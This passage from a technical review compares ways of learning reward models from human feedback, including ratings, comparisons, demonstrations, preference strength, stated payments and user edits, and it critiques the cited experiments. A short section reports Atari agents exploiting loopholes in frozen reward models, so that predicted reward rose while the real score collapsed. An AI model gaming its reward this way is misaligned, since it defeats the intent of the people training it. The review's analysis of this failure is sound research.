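Metz and colleagues generated five datasets for each task, trained a separate reward model on each form of feedback and then trained new agents on those reward models. When the feedback contained no errors, some forms produced agents as good as the experts in three of the tasks. In others, such as the swimmer and the ant, agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, though demonstrations worked best for the swimmer. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and the researchers conclude that comparisons may not be the best form of feedback, despite their reputation.

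The study mainly compares sources of feedback. It doesn't measure what is lost by converting feedback to pairs, because four of the six forms became pairs before any learning took place. No reward model learned from a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, or from a correction as a choice among all possible changes. Demonstrations and corrections used the same expert clips and differed only in the rejected item, so any difference between their results shows the effect of the designer's choice of rejected item.

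The comparison between descriptions and descriptive preferences comes closest to testing what is lost when feedback is converted to pairs. Both used the same clusters and average rewards, but descriptions gave the rewards as numbers and descriptive preferences used them only to rank pairs. Both were among the best performers, so discarding the numbers did no obvious harm, at least with 10,000 clusters and a teacher that never erred. But this teacher had a large advantage over any person because it reported the average true reward in thousands of small regions, which is close to providing the reward function itself. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people.

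They also tested how errors affect each form of feedback. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, they added random noise to the marks or rewards behind the feedback. A comparison flipped only if the noise reversed the order of the two returns, so most errors fell on segments of similar quality. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded positions and actions. As the noise increased, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons agreed much less with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were less affected. Agents were often surprisingly robust even when the reward models had become much less accurate.

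Moderate noise sometimes improved an agent's performance, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the reward model from becoming too confident about nearly equal pairs. How well a form of feedback tolerated noise in this study depends partly on how they added it. For example, a clumsy demonstrator has to recover from their mistakes, so their demonstration is quite different from an expert's recording with random noise added.

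With less feedback, results worsened less for comparisons than for ratings or descriptions. This might be a reason to use comparisons when data is scarce. However, the researchers sampled the smaller datasets from the full ones, after using all the data to work out the rating bands and clusters. They note that starting with a small dataset might have given different results for ratings and descriptions.

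### Accurate rewards and good behaviour

Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor guide to how well an agent trained on it would perform. They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on behaviour held back from training. In the movement tasks, the correlation was high for most forms of feedback, but not for demonstrations or corrections. Yet agents trained on demonstrations came close to the experts in the humanoid task, despite the low correlation. In the ant task, reward models with a high correlation produced mediocre agents.

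Two things could explain this. An agent needs only a reward that leads it towards good behaviour, so a reward model that scores expert behaviour above everything else may be good enough, even if it ranks poor behaviours in the wrong order. A reward model can also be accurate on a fixed set of clips but wrong about behaviour outside that set, and an agent tends to find and exploit such errors as it trains.

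Ibarz and colleagues saw this happen in Atari games. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents learned to exploit loopholes, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers found no lasting exploitation when people or programs kept comparing new clips during training and could mark down such behaviour as it appeared. Metz and colleagues also used fixed reward models, so loopholes may account for some of their poor results.

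This makes the harm done by conversion harder to measure. A conversion may distort the learned reward without harming behaviour, or look harmless on held-out data but still leave a loophole. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they measure only the reward model's accuracy.

Metz and colleagues combined all six forms of feedback by putting the predictions of their reward models on the same scale and averaging them. A second version gave more weight to the reward models that were more certain. In the cheetah task, the combination matched the best single form. In the walker task, it did no better than the average of the single forms, and sometimes worse. One reason may be that averaging in a weak form can cancel the benefit of having several. In preliminary experiments on the cheetah, every combination of two forms that left out corrections, the weakest form there, did better than either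 form alone.

### Partial orderings

LEOPARD, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one reward model on all the feedback at once. It represents feedback as partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others and leave the rest unordered. A comparison orders two clips. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done so far, and demonstrations of what to avoid rank below it. If the person has also ranked the demonstrations against each other, the ordering includes that ranking.

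For each trajectory τ in an ordering, the method calculates the chance that a person would choose it from a set containing τ and everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(β · r(τ)) / (exp(β · r(τ)) + Σ exp(β · r(τ′))),

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ below τ. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of the whole ordering. If the ordering ranks every item, this is the Plackett-Luce model.

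Suppose a person supplies two demonstrations and says which is better, and the agent has made two attempts. Let the rewards be 2 and 1 for the demonstrations and 0 for each attempt, with β = 1. The better demonstration has a 61% chance of ranking above the other three trajectories, and the other demonstration has a 58% chance of ranking above the two attempts. Nothing ranks below the attempts, so they add no further factor, and the probability of the ordering is 0.61 × 0.58, or about 35%.

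Five pairs could express the same ordering, so a partial ordering contains no more information than a complete list of pairs. Unlike the usual conversion, LEOPARD keeps the complete list. It ranks each demonstration above all the agent's attempts, including new ones as training continues, whereas most pipelines pair a demonstration with only one or two alternatives. This ordering will be wrong if the agent becomes better than the demonstrator, as happened in two of the nine Atari games.

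Brown and colleagues prove that if the negative logarithm of the probability of all the feedback is below log 2, or about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ordering the person gave. They show that some simpler ways of extending reward-rational choice to several demonstrations lack this property. Suppose a person demonstrates a decent behaviour and an excellent one, and ranks the excellent one higher. A learner that only requires the demonstrations as a group to score higher than the agent's attempts can give the excellent behaviour a very high reward and still rate the decent one below what the agent already does. The agent will then never reach the excellent behaviour if it has to pass through the decent one to discover it.

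The experiments compared LEOPARD with two baselines on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs for each setting. A program generated all the feedback, including comparisons with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The main baseline was the common two-stage approach, which first learns a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal and then adjusts it using comparisons. The other was adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), which also uses both kinds of feedback. The table gives average final rewards, using the best setting for each baseline on each task.

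| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage: demonstrations, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP: demonstrations and comparisons | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD: demonstrations and comparisons | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| LEOPARD: comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD: good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
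| LEOPARD: good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| LEOPARD: all three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

When the feedback consisted of demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD beat both other methods on every task by a wide margin. The Cliff Walking figures exclude runs in which the agent fell off the cliff so often that its score would have dominated the average. This removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and between 1 and 7 of the two-stage method's, depending on the setting.

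The two-stage method may have been a weak baseline, though. Its first stage alone, with twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons, scored higher than the full method on all four tasks, reaching 849 in Cliff Walking and 1,780 in Ant. Either halving the demonstrations greatly reduced performance, or the second stage erased much of what the reward model had learned from them. Brown and colleagues warn about this kind of forgetting, and training on all the feedback throughout is a sensible remedy. But LEOPARD's advantage could come from this remedy rather than from its partial orderings. Distinguishing these explanations would have required training on the same orderings split into pairs, and neither baseline was trained that way.

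No mixture of feedback was best in every task. Good demonstrations alone scored highest in two tasks, and combining them with comparisons scored highest in Half Cheetah, though that lead was small compared with the variation between runs. Bad demonstrations helped in Cliff Walking, where avoiding one disastrous mistake matters a great deal, but lowered scores in Half Cheetah and Ant. The total amount of feedback stayed roughly constant, so adding bad demonstrations meant using fewer good ones. When the budget is limited, these results support collecting more than one form of feedback only where each adds something the others lack.

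### Ratings as rankings

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, present a method called R4 that learns from ratings without first reducing them to pairs. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", numbered from 0 upwards. In each training step, the method takes one clip from each class, predicts their returns and ranks the predictions from lowest to highest. With n classes, it then minimises

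loss = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − rating)².

If the reward model ranks the good clip first but swaps the other two, those two ranks are each off by 1 and the loss is 2/3. Ranks change only in whole-number jumps, which provide no useful gradient for training a neural network, so the method uses a smooth approximation.

An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), divides the scale of predicted returns into numerical bands, one for each rating class, and pushes each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its band. R4 uses only the order of the classes. The researchers prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the reward model is flexible enough, a reward function minimises R4's loss if and only if it gives every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated one.

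A designer could impose the same conditions by pairing every clip with every clip from a different class. R4 therefore discards the size of the gaps between ratings, just as pairs do, but its advantage is that it gets more relations from each judgement. If a person sorts 100 clips evenly into five classes, the ratings imply 4,000 pairs. To make 100 separate comparisons, the person would have to watch 200 clips. The 4,000 pairs are far from independent, but they constrain the reward much more than 100 do.

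The researchers used simulated feedback to compare R4 with RbRL and with three methods that learn from comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). The table shows final returns on six simulated movement tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | Best method using comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
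| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 did significantly better than the other four methods on four tasks and about as well as RbRL on the other two. Every method received the same number of judgements, so the teacher had to watch twice as many clips for the methods that used comparisons. But each rating could also carry more information than a comparison. On the walking task, the simulated teacher began with 16 classes, so a rating could convey up to four bits, and it never put a clip in the wrong class. Some of R4's advantage may also come from its rule for choosing clips and from getting more feedback early in training, though it did about as well without either on two of the three tasks tested further.

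The cheetah results again show that a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to an agent's performance. Kharyal and colleagues measured how similarly the learned and true rewards ranked the behaviour seen during training, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. R4 trained the best agent on the cheetah task even though it scored 0.60, while the three methods using comparisons scored between 0.81 and 0.88.

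Eight people also rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose how many rating classes to use, and used between 4 and 12. Trained on 100 ratings from each person, R4 averaged a return of 1,410 on the hopping task, compared with 724 for RbRL, and it also did better on the reaching task. On the reaching task, R4 performed only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

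So people can supply ratings that are good enough for this method, even when each person uses the scale differently. The study had no group that made comparisons, so it gives no evidence that people do better with ratings. Seven of the eight participants also had a background in computing or AI, and all of them received guidance on what good and bad behaviour looks like.

### Simulated teachers and people

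Simulated teachers are useful for testing learning methods because researchers can give two methods exactly the same feedback and repeat the experiment many times, so they know that any difference in results comes from the methods. If a method fails with perfect feedback, the teacher can't be the cause. The simulated experiments are therefore good evidence that R4 uses ratings better than RbRL does and that LEOPARD uses mixed feedback better than the two-stage approach.

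Simulations are much weaker evidence about which form of feedback to collect from people, because the researchers decide how accurate each form is and how much effort it takes. Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative form depends on how reliable the person is, so assuming a different error rate may change which form performs best. Comparing 10,000 demonstrations with 10,000 comparisons also does not account for how much longer it takes to demonstrate a behaviour than to choose between two clips.

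Simulated teachers are also limited because they compute their feedback from a reward function, so that feedback conveys only information about rewards. They have no reasons for their corrections, no separate standards for style and safety, and no particular motive for choosing one form of feedback over another. A reward model can in principle represent all the information in their feedback, so these experiments can't detect the loss of anything that doesn't fit into a reward. The experiments therefore probably make converting feedback to pairs look safer than it is.

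Real people also differ from simulated ones in ways that are hard to predict. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced their program with human contractors, the agents did about as well in most games, better in one and clearly worse in three. The contractors, trying to help, tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent earned reward for these movements and learned to repeat them even though they achieved nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked the agent down for dying, although dying does not lower the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues counted this as an error, but it may have been what the contractors wanted.

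Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that fewer than half of the proposed methods had been tested on people other than their inventors. The two studies with human participants described here are small. They also leave open the most practical question, which is what form of feedback the same people would give best under ordinary conditions, because Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrations difficult and Kharyal and colleagues collected only ratings.

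## Annotation experiments: ratings, strength of preference and comparisons

Converting ratings into pairs assumes that annotators would also prefer the higher-rated answer in a direct comparison. Researchers can check this by collecting both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. They can also ask annotators to record how strongly they prefer an answer, and test the effect of using this information in training.

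### Rating and comparing the same answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is the best-known test of whether ratings and direct comparisons agree. It used answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Paid annotators rated 1,000 answers from 1 to 7 and compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. GPT-3.5 did both tasks for about 42,000 pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, counting equal ratings as a tie, and compared each result with the direct comparison. They report that the two disagreed for 58% of pairs judged by people and 59.4% of those judged by GPT-3.5, although their tables swap the two figures.

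These percentages mix two kinds of mismatch, which the tables make it possible to separate.

| Ratings and comparisons of a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

True reversals were therefore much rarer than the headline figure suggests. Ties were common partly because people gave about 80% of the answers one of the three marks above 4.

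Pipelines usually drop ties, so when ratings are converted to preferences, only the pairs with a winner are kept. People's ratings produced a winner in 59% of the pairs. In those pairs, the direct comparison gave the same winner 46% of the time, a tie 30% of the time and the opposite winner 24% of the time.

The format may not be the cause of this disagreement, because 13 people did the rating and a different 13 did the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often people agree when they all make comparisons, by checking one annotator's choice against the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, with half a point given when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons was 63.1%, so changing the format as well as the people seems to have added little disagreement. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because each label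 in the test of ratings against comparisons combined three people's judgements and should have been steadier than one person's.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Ties cause disagreement within a single format too. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and another picked a winner.

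GPT-3.5's results are better evidence that format matters, because the same model did both tasks. However, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which probably explains many of its ties. GPT-4 was inconsistent in 50% of cases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found widespread inconsistency between scores and comparisons in every AI judge it tested, particularly on harder questions.

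Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown side by side. These disagreed with the ratings of single answers in 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same scale. Seeing the alternative, or raters' inconsistency, may therefore matter as much as whether people rate or choose. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when rating and when choosing, but their account is muddled. According to the abstract, raters rewarded dense answers, but in the worked example they penalised one for being dense.

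Some reversals are probably still real. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological experiments from as early as 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the rejected one a higher number. Adding annotators would not remove such reversals. It's impossible to tell from Bansal's data how many of the 14.2% are of this kind, because nobody in the study gave both ratings and comparisons.

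### How the test affects which model wins

The format of the judgements also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

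| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The paper overstates the second row when it describes each form of training as doing best on its own kind of test. With 553 prompts, sampling error on a win rate is about four points either way, so a lead of 0.7 points means very little. The figures support the narrower claim that training on comparisons had an advantage when people compared answers and none when they rated them. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore see a bigger improvement than users do, since users normally see one answer at a time.

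The model trained on comparisons also learned from more labels, about 46,500 compared with 24,600. But the results still depended on the form of evaluation when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs before training, so the loss function can't fully explain the difference.

### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

Ratings and comparisons agree far better when the same person gives both in one sitting. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA collected this way. For each prompt, three to five annotators rated two answers on five-level scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short justification. They could reject both answers but couldn't declare a tie. The final preferences, scored by direction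 and strength, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings.

That figure is probably too high. Someone who has just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, and the researchers kept only the three most similar preferences for each prompt. Bansal's study understates agreement because it used different people for the ratings and the comparisons. If careful annotators rated and compared answers on separate days, the agreement between their ratings and comparisons would presumably fall somewhere between the two figures.

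Even under these favourable conditions, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness mark. Deriving pairs from those marks would discard all of these preferences.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether this matters for training. They used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on annotators' stated preferences and, separately, on pairs converted from the helpfulness ratings. An AI judge scored the resulting models on three benchmarks of chat quality.

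| Benchmark | Before training | Stated preferences | Pairs converted from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
| MT-Bench | 8.22 | 8.66 | 8.61 |

The model trained on converted pairs did worse on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on MT-Bench. On the other two, it scored lower than it had before training. This is the most direct evidence that pairs derived from ratings are a poorer training signal than pairs people compared directly. However, it comes from a single dataset, and the two sets of pairs probably covered somewhat different prompts, since ties were excluded from each set separately.

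### Training on the strength of a preference

The NVIDIA data also made it possible to measure what a reward model loses when "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Let d be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, and let m be 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths. Wang and colleagues compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), with two that use the strength:

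margin: −log σ(d − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(d).

Suppose an annotator rates one answer much better than another, and the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The margin loss is high even though the model ranked the answers correctly, because the score gap is well below the required margin of 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating each strong preference three times in the data.

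They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher score.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 |

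Ratings and strength-scaled preferences did about equally well, and combining them did best. Extrapolating the change between the ratings model and the combined model raised the score further, to 94.1. When Wang and colleagues instead trained on the ratings and then on pairs converted from those same ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with the ratings alone, as expected given that the converted pairs contain no new judgements.

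They conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it. The evidence is rather thin. They picked each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not good evidence, and even the 1.2-point gain from the plain loss to the scaled loss is modest. With DPO, using strength of preference barely changed AlpacaEval scores, which were 40.4 with the plain loss, 41.1 with a margin and 41.0 with scaling.

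RewardBench itself has since fallen out of favour. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rejects it because the best models score above 95% and because some tests contain giveaways, such as different formatting for right and wrong answers in the mathematics questions.

Both of the losses that use strength depend on numbers that a designer chose. Nobody has shown that "much better" should count exactly three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the spacing from the data instead. Their model has a threshold ζ(k) for each level of strength k, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B by at least that level is

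P(A better by at least level k) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − ζ(k)).

If, for example, the thresholds were 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the reward gap were 2, annotators would call A at least slightly better 82% of the time, at least better 62% of the time and much better 27% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together.

With a Llama model and the NVIDIA data, this method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain loss. Its advantage over other methods that use preference strength was less consistent. Its main version had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that its errors were much smaller. However, they penalised large thresholds during training, which tends to shrink the whole reward scale, so the error sizes may not be comparable.

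A more telling test measured how well the reward gaps predicted the preference strength that annotators had recorded on 448 held-out pairs. The new method predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. For reward models trained with older strength-based losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, the best figures were 16% and 49%. A reward model can therefore be good at predicting which response annotators prefer but poor at predicting how strongly they prefer it.

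### Putting a price on an improvement

Labels such as "much better" rank preferences by strength, but they don't show whether one big improvement is worth three small ones or thirty. Whitfill and Slocum proved that comparisons within prompts can't settle trade-offs between prompts, and they asked annotators for amounts of money instead. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five annotators chose the better answer in each pair and stated the most they would happily pay to get it rather than the worse one. For some pairs, they expressed the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

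The researchers present two pairs as typical of high and low values. An annotator gave 6.34 to a proper explanation of data structures when the alternative was "#NAME?", and 0.13 to a more formal definition of the nuclear family. The ordering is sensible, but "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so the first example may reflect a fault in the data rather than a model's answer.

Annotators reported that stating an amount made each label take 6% to 10% longer. The paper describes this estimate as anecdotal, but even twice that increase would be small. Only one person labelled each pair used in training, and annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set.

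To use the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced DPO's usual loss with the squared difference between the predicted gap in reward and the stated amount. This is a form of difference regression that uses amounts of money instead of ratings. On held-out pairs, the model trained this way predicted the amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than one trained by ordinary DPO on the choices alone.

The comparison favours the model trained on amounts. It was trained to minimise the same error that the test measured, using labels from the same annotators, while ordinary DPO had no amounts to learn from. Mean squared error also penalises predictions on the wrong scale. If the true gaps are 1 and 3, a model that predicts 4 and 12 has the order and ratio exactly right but an error of 45, while a model that predicts 2 for both has an error of 1. Whitfill and Slocum reduced this problem by putting the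 amounts on roughly the same scale as ordinary DPO's rewards. A fairer test would also have fitted the best scale for each model's predictions, or checked whether the models ranked the improvements in the right order. The result still shows that the amounts aren't pure noise, because a model trained on noise could not predict new ones.

They also found that the stated amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This argument doesn't work as it stands, because the logistic assumption applies to errors in judging a single pair, not to how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

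Their most convincing experiment measured what the theorem is about. Annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts. They chose and priced the better answer to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counting as correct for both. However, annotators who have just priced three answers may simply add up the prices to choose a model, and the researchers expanded this version of the experiment after a promising pilot.

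Training on error-free preference strengths from an existing reward model, rather than from people, led to a 50% higher average reward than training on choices. The gains were smaller with the human data.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
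| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, training on amounts didn't get more pairs right overall, but it did better on the important ones and worse on matters of style. The Claude rows matter most because Claude's judgements of importance didn't come from the annotators whose prices were used in training.

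The size of the effect is very uncertain, however. Both models ranked held-out pairs barely better than chance. When the researchers changed the penalty for drifting from the original model, plain accuracy was 50% for choices and 65% for amounts at one setting, and 34% for both at another. Accuracy that far below chance suggests a problem with the test. The 55% increase in Arena-Hard wins is a difference of about ten answers out of 500, and the paper gives no margin of error.

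Annotators stated what they would pay, but no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between stated and actual willingness to pay. Exaggeration would matter only if it were uneven, because the researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. For example, people may readily promise a large sum for accurate medical advice to a stranger but be more honest about what they would pay for better formatting. The theorem also concerns a developer's priorities, which might differ from those of the five hired annotators.

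Whitfill and Slocum compared amounts of money only with plain choices. They did not test a cheaper alternative, graded labels with a scaled loss, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on asking about money and how much would come from any record of preference strength.

### Noise and calibration

The standard objection to numerical feedback is that scores are noisy and poorly calibrated across people. A noisy annotator might give the same answer a 6 today and a 4 tomorrow, and more labels help with that. Poor calibration means that two people who think an answer is equally good give it different scores, and this persists however often each of them repeats the task.

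Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, provide the best-controlled evidence that ratings are less reliable than comparisons. Fifteen experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared the paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement between experts on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting. Each expert made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers.

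The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how experts use the scale. That can explain only part of it, because an expert who marks every painting one point lower still produces the same ranking. A five-point scale also forces many ties among 50 paintings, and a finer scale might have narrowed the gap. Ratings were still useful in the study, because comparisons alone gave an order with no fixed units. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores agreed closely only when the researchers anchored the scores to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

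AI judges show a similar weakness. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), their comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their scores, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge.

By contrast, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses, and the average correlation between any two raters was 0.967. Their ratings were also close in absolute terms, which shows that poor calibration isn't inevitable. However, few annotation projects come near this level of agreement, and it probably requires responses of very uneven quality.

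Graded preferences have calibration problems too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company most often called an answer "better", while those from another gave more hedged judgements. The two groups worked on different prompts, so habit may not be the only cause. Learned thresholds can correct for some of these problems. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted training labels by one level of strength, the reward model did about as well as before, even when they shifted every label. However, one set of thresholds can't correct for annotators in the same dataset who use the levels differently.

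Dropping numerical ratings doesn't guarantee sound judgements either. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no real preference, particularly on questions of value, and give an answer only because the task requires one. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points out of 100. Some of that change may reflect the loss of people with different opinions. But an annotator without a preference will still choose one of two answers, and the resulting pair looks the same as one that records a real preference.

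Recording how strong a preference is can help identify such pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again three days later in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small, so this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, designers who keep the strength ratings can give less weight to the less stable judgements, even if the ratings are too rough to measure value exactly.

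## Language-model experiments with demonstrations and user edits

People who edit an assistant's draft for their own use give feedback without being asked. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to learn from the same edits. A designer can treat the edited text as an example to imitate, treat it as preferred to the original draft, or measure how much the person had to change.

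### Three uses of one edit

Suppose the assistant drafts "Please fix the boiler or I will withhold rent" and the tenant changes it to "Please fix the boiler by Friday". Call her request x, the draft y and her version y′. Let π be the language model in training and π₀ the original model, so that π(y | x) is the probability of writing y in response to x. The three objectives are

imitation: maximise the average of log π(y′ | x)

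pair: maximise the average of log σ(β · [log(π(y′ | x)/π₀(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))])

cost: fit f(x, y) to the edit distance, then minimise the average of f(x, y) + β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the model's own drafts.

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

Training the model to imitate the tenant's edited sentence makes every word in it more likely, including the four she left unchanged. The training doesn't use the draft, so her edit has the same effect as if she had written the sentence from scratch.

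The second objective is DPO. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so the four opening words have the same probability in both sentences and cancel out. Training then compares "by Friday" with "or I will withhold rent", which locates her change better than a reward model that scores whole emails. Only the shared words before the first change cancel exactly, because any later ones follow different text.

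The pair omits the size of the change, and it constrains only the relative probability of the two sentences. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of her ending and halves that of the threat, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss would fall by the same amount if training left the probability of her ending unchanged and cut that of the threat to a quarter of its original value.

Misra and colleagues use edit distance for the cost, which is the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The tenant's edit takes two replacements and three deletions, and dividing these five changes by the draft's nine words gives a cost of 0.56. This measures how much she changed, but not which words she removed or what she wrote instead.

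*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) used edit distance to measure the user's effort. Edit distance puts every request on a common scale, which pairwise preferences lack, but effort can be a poor guide to importance, since correcting a dangerous dose may take a smaller edit than adjusting the tone of an email.

The three objectives also treat accepted drafts differently. If the tenant sends a draft unchanged, imitation reinforces it and the edit cost is zero. But the preference pair contains two identical texts, so its loss is constant and the model learns nothing from her approval.

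None of the three includes her reason for the edit. Gao and colleagues tried to infer it by having GPT-4 describe a preference that would explain each edit. They added these descriptions to the prompt when similar requests came up later, without retraining the model. In their tests, this led to less editing than the other methods they compared.

### The assumption behind edit pairs

In most preference datasets, a model writes both responses and a person chooses between them. In an edit pair, the model writes only the rejected response, and the preferred one depends on it. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model can still hold if people's edits satisfy what they call the balance equation:

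q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x).

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a person who receives y changes it to y′, and π\* is the ideal system, which minimises expected editing cost plus the usual penalty for departing from the original model. If the ideal system is ten times as likely to ask for a repair by Friday as to threaten to withhold rent, then people who receive the threat must change it to the request ten times as often as people who receive the request change it to the threat.

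The same two texts can enter the logs in either order, depending on which one the model wrote. If c(x, y) is the expected cost of editing y, the balance equation implies that

P(y′ is the edited version) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with negative edit distance as the reward. Enough pairs would therefore reveal differences in expected edit distance, even though no single pair includes the distance.

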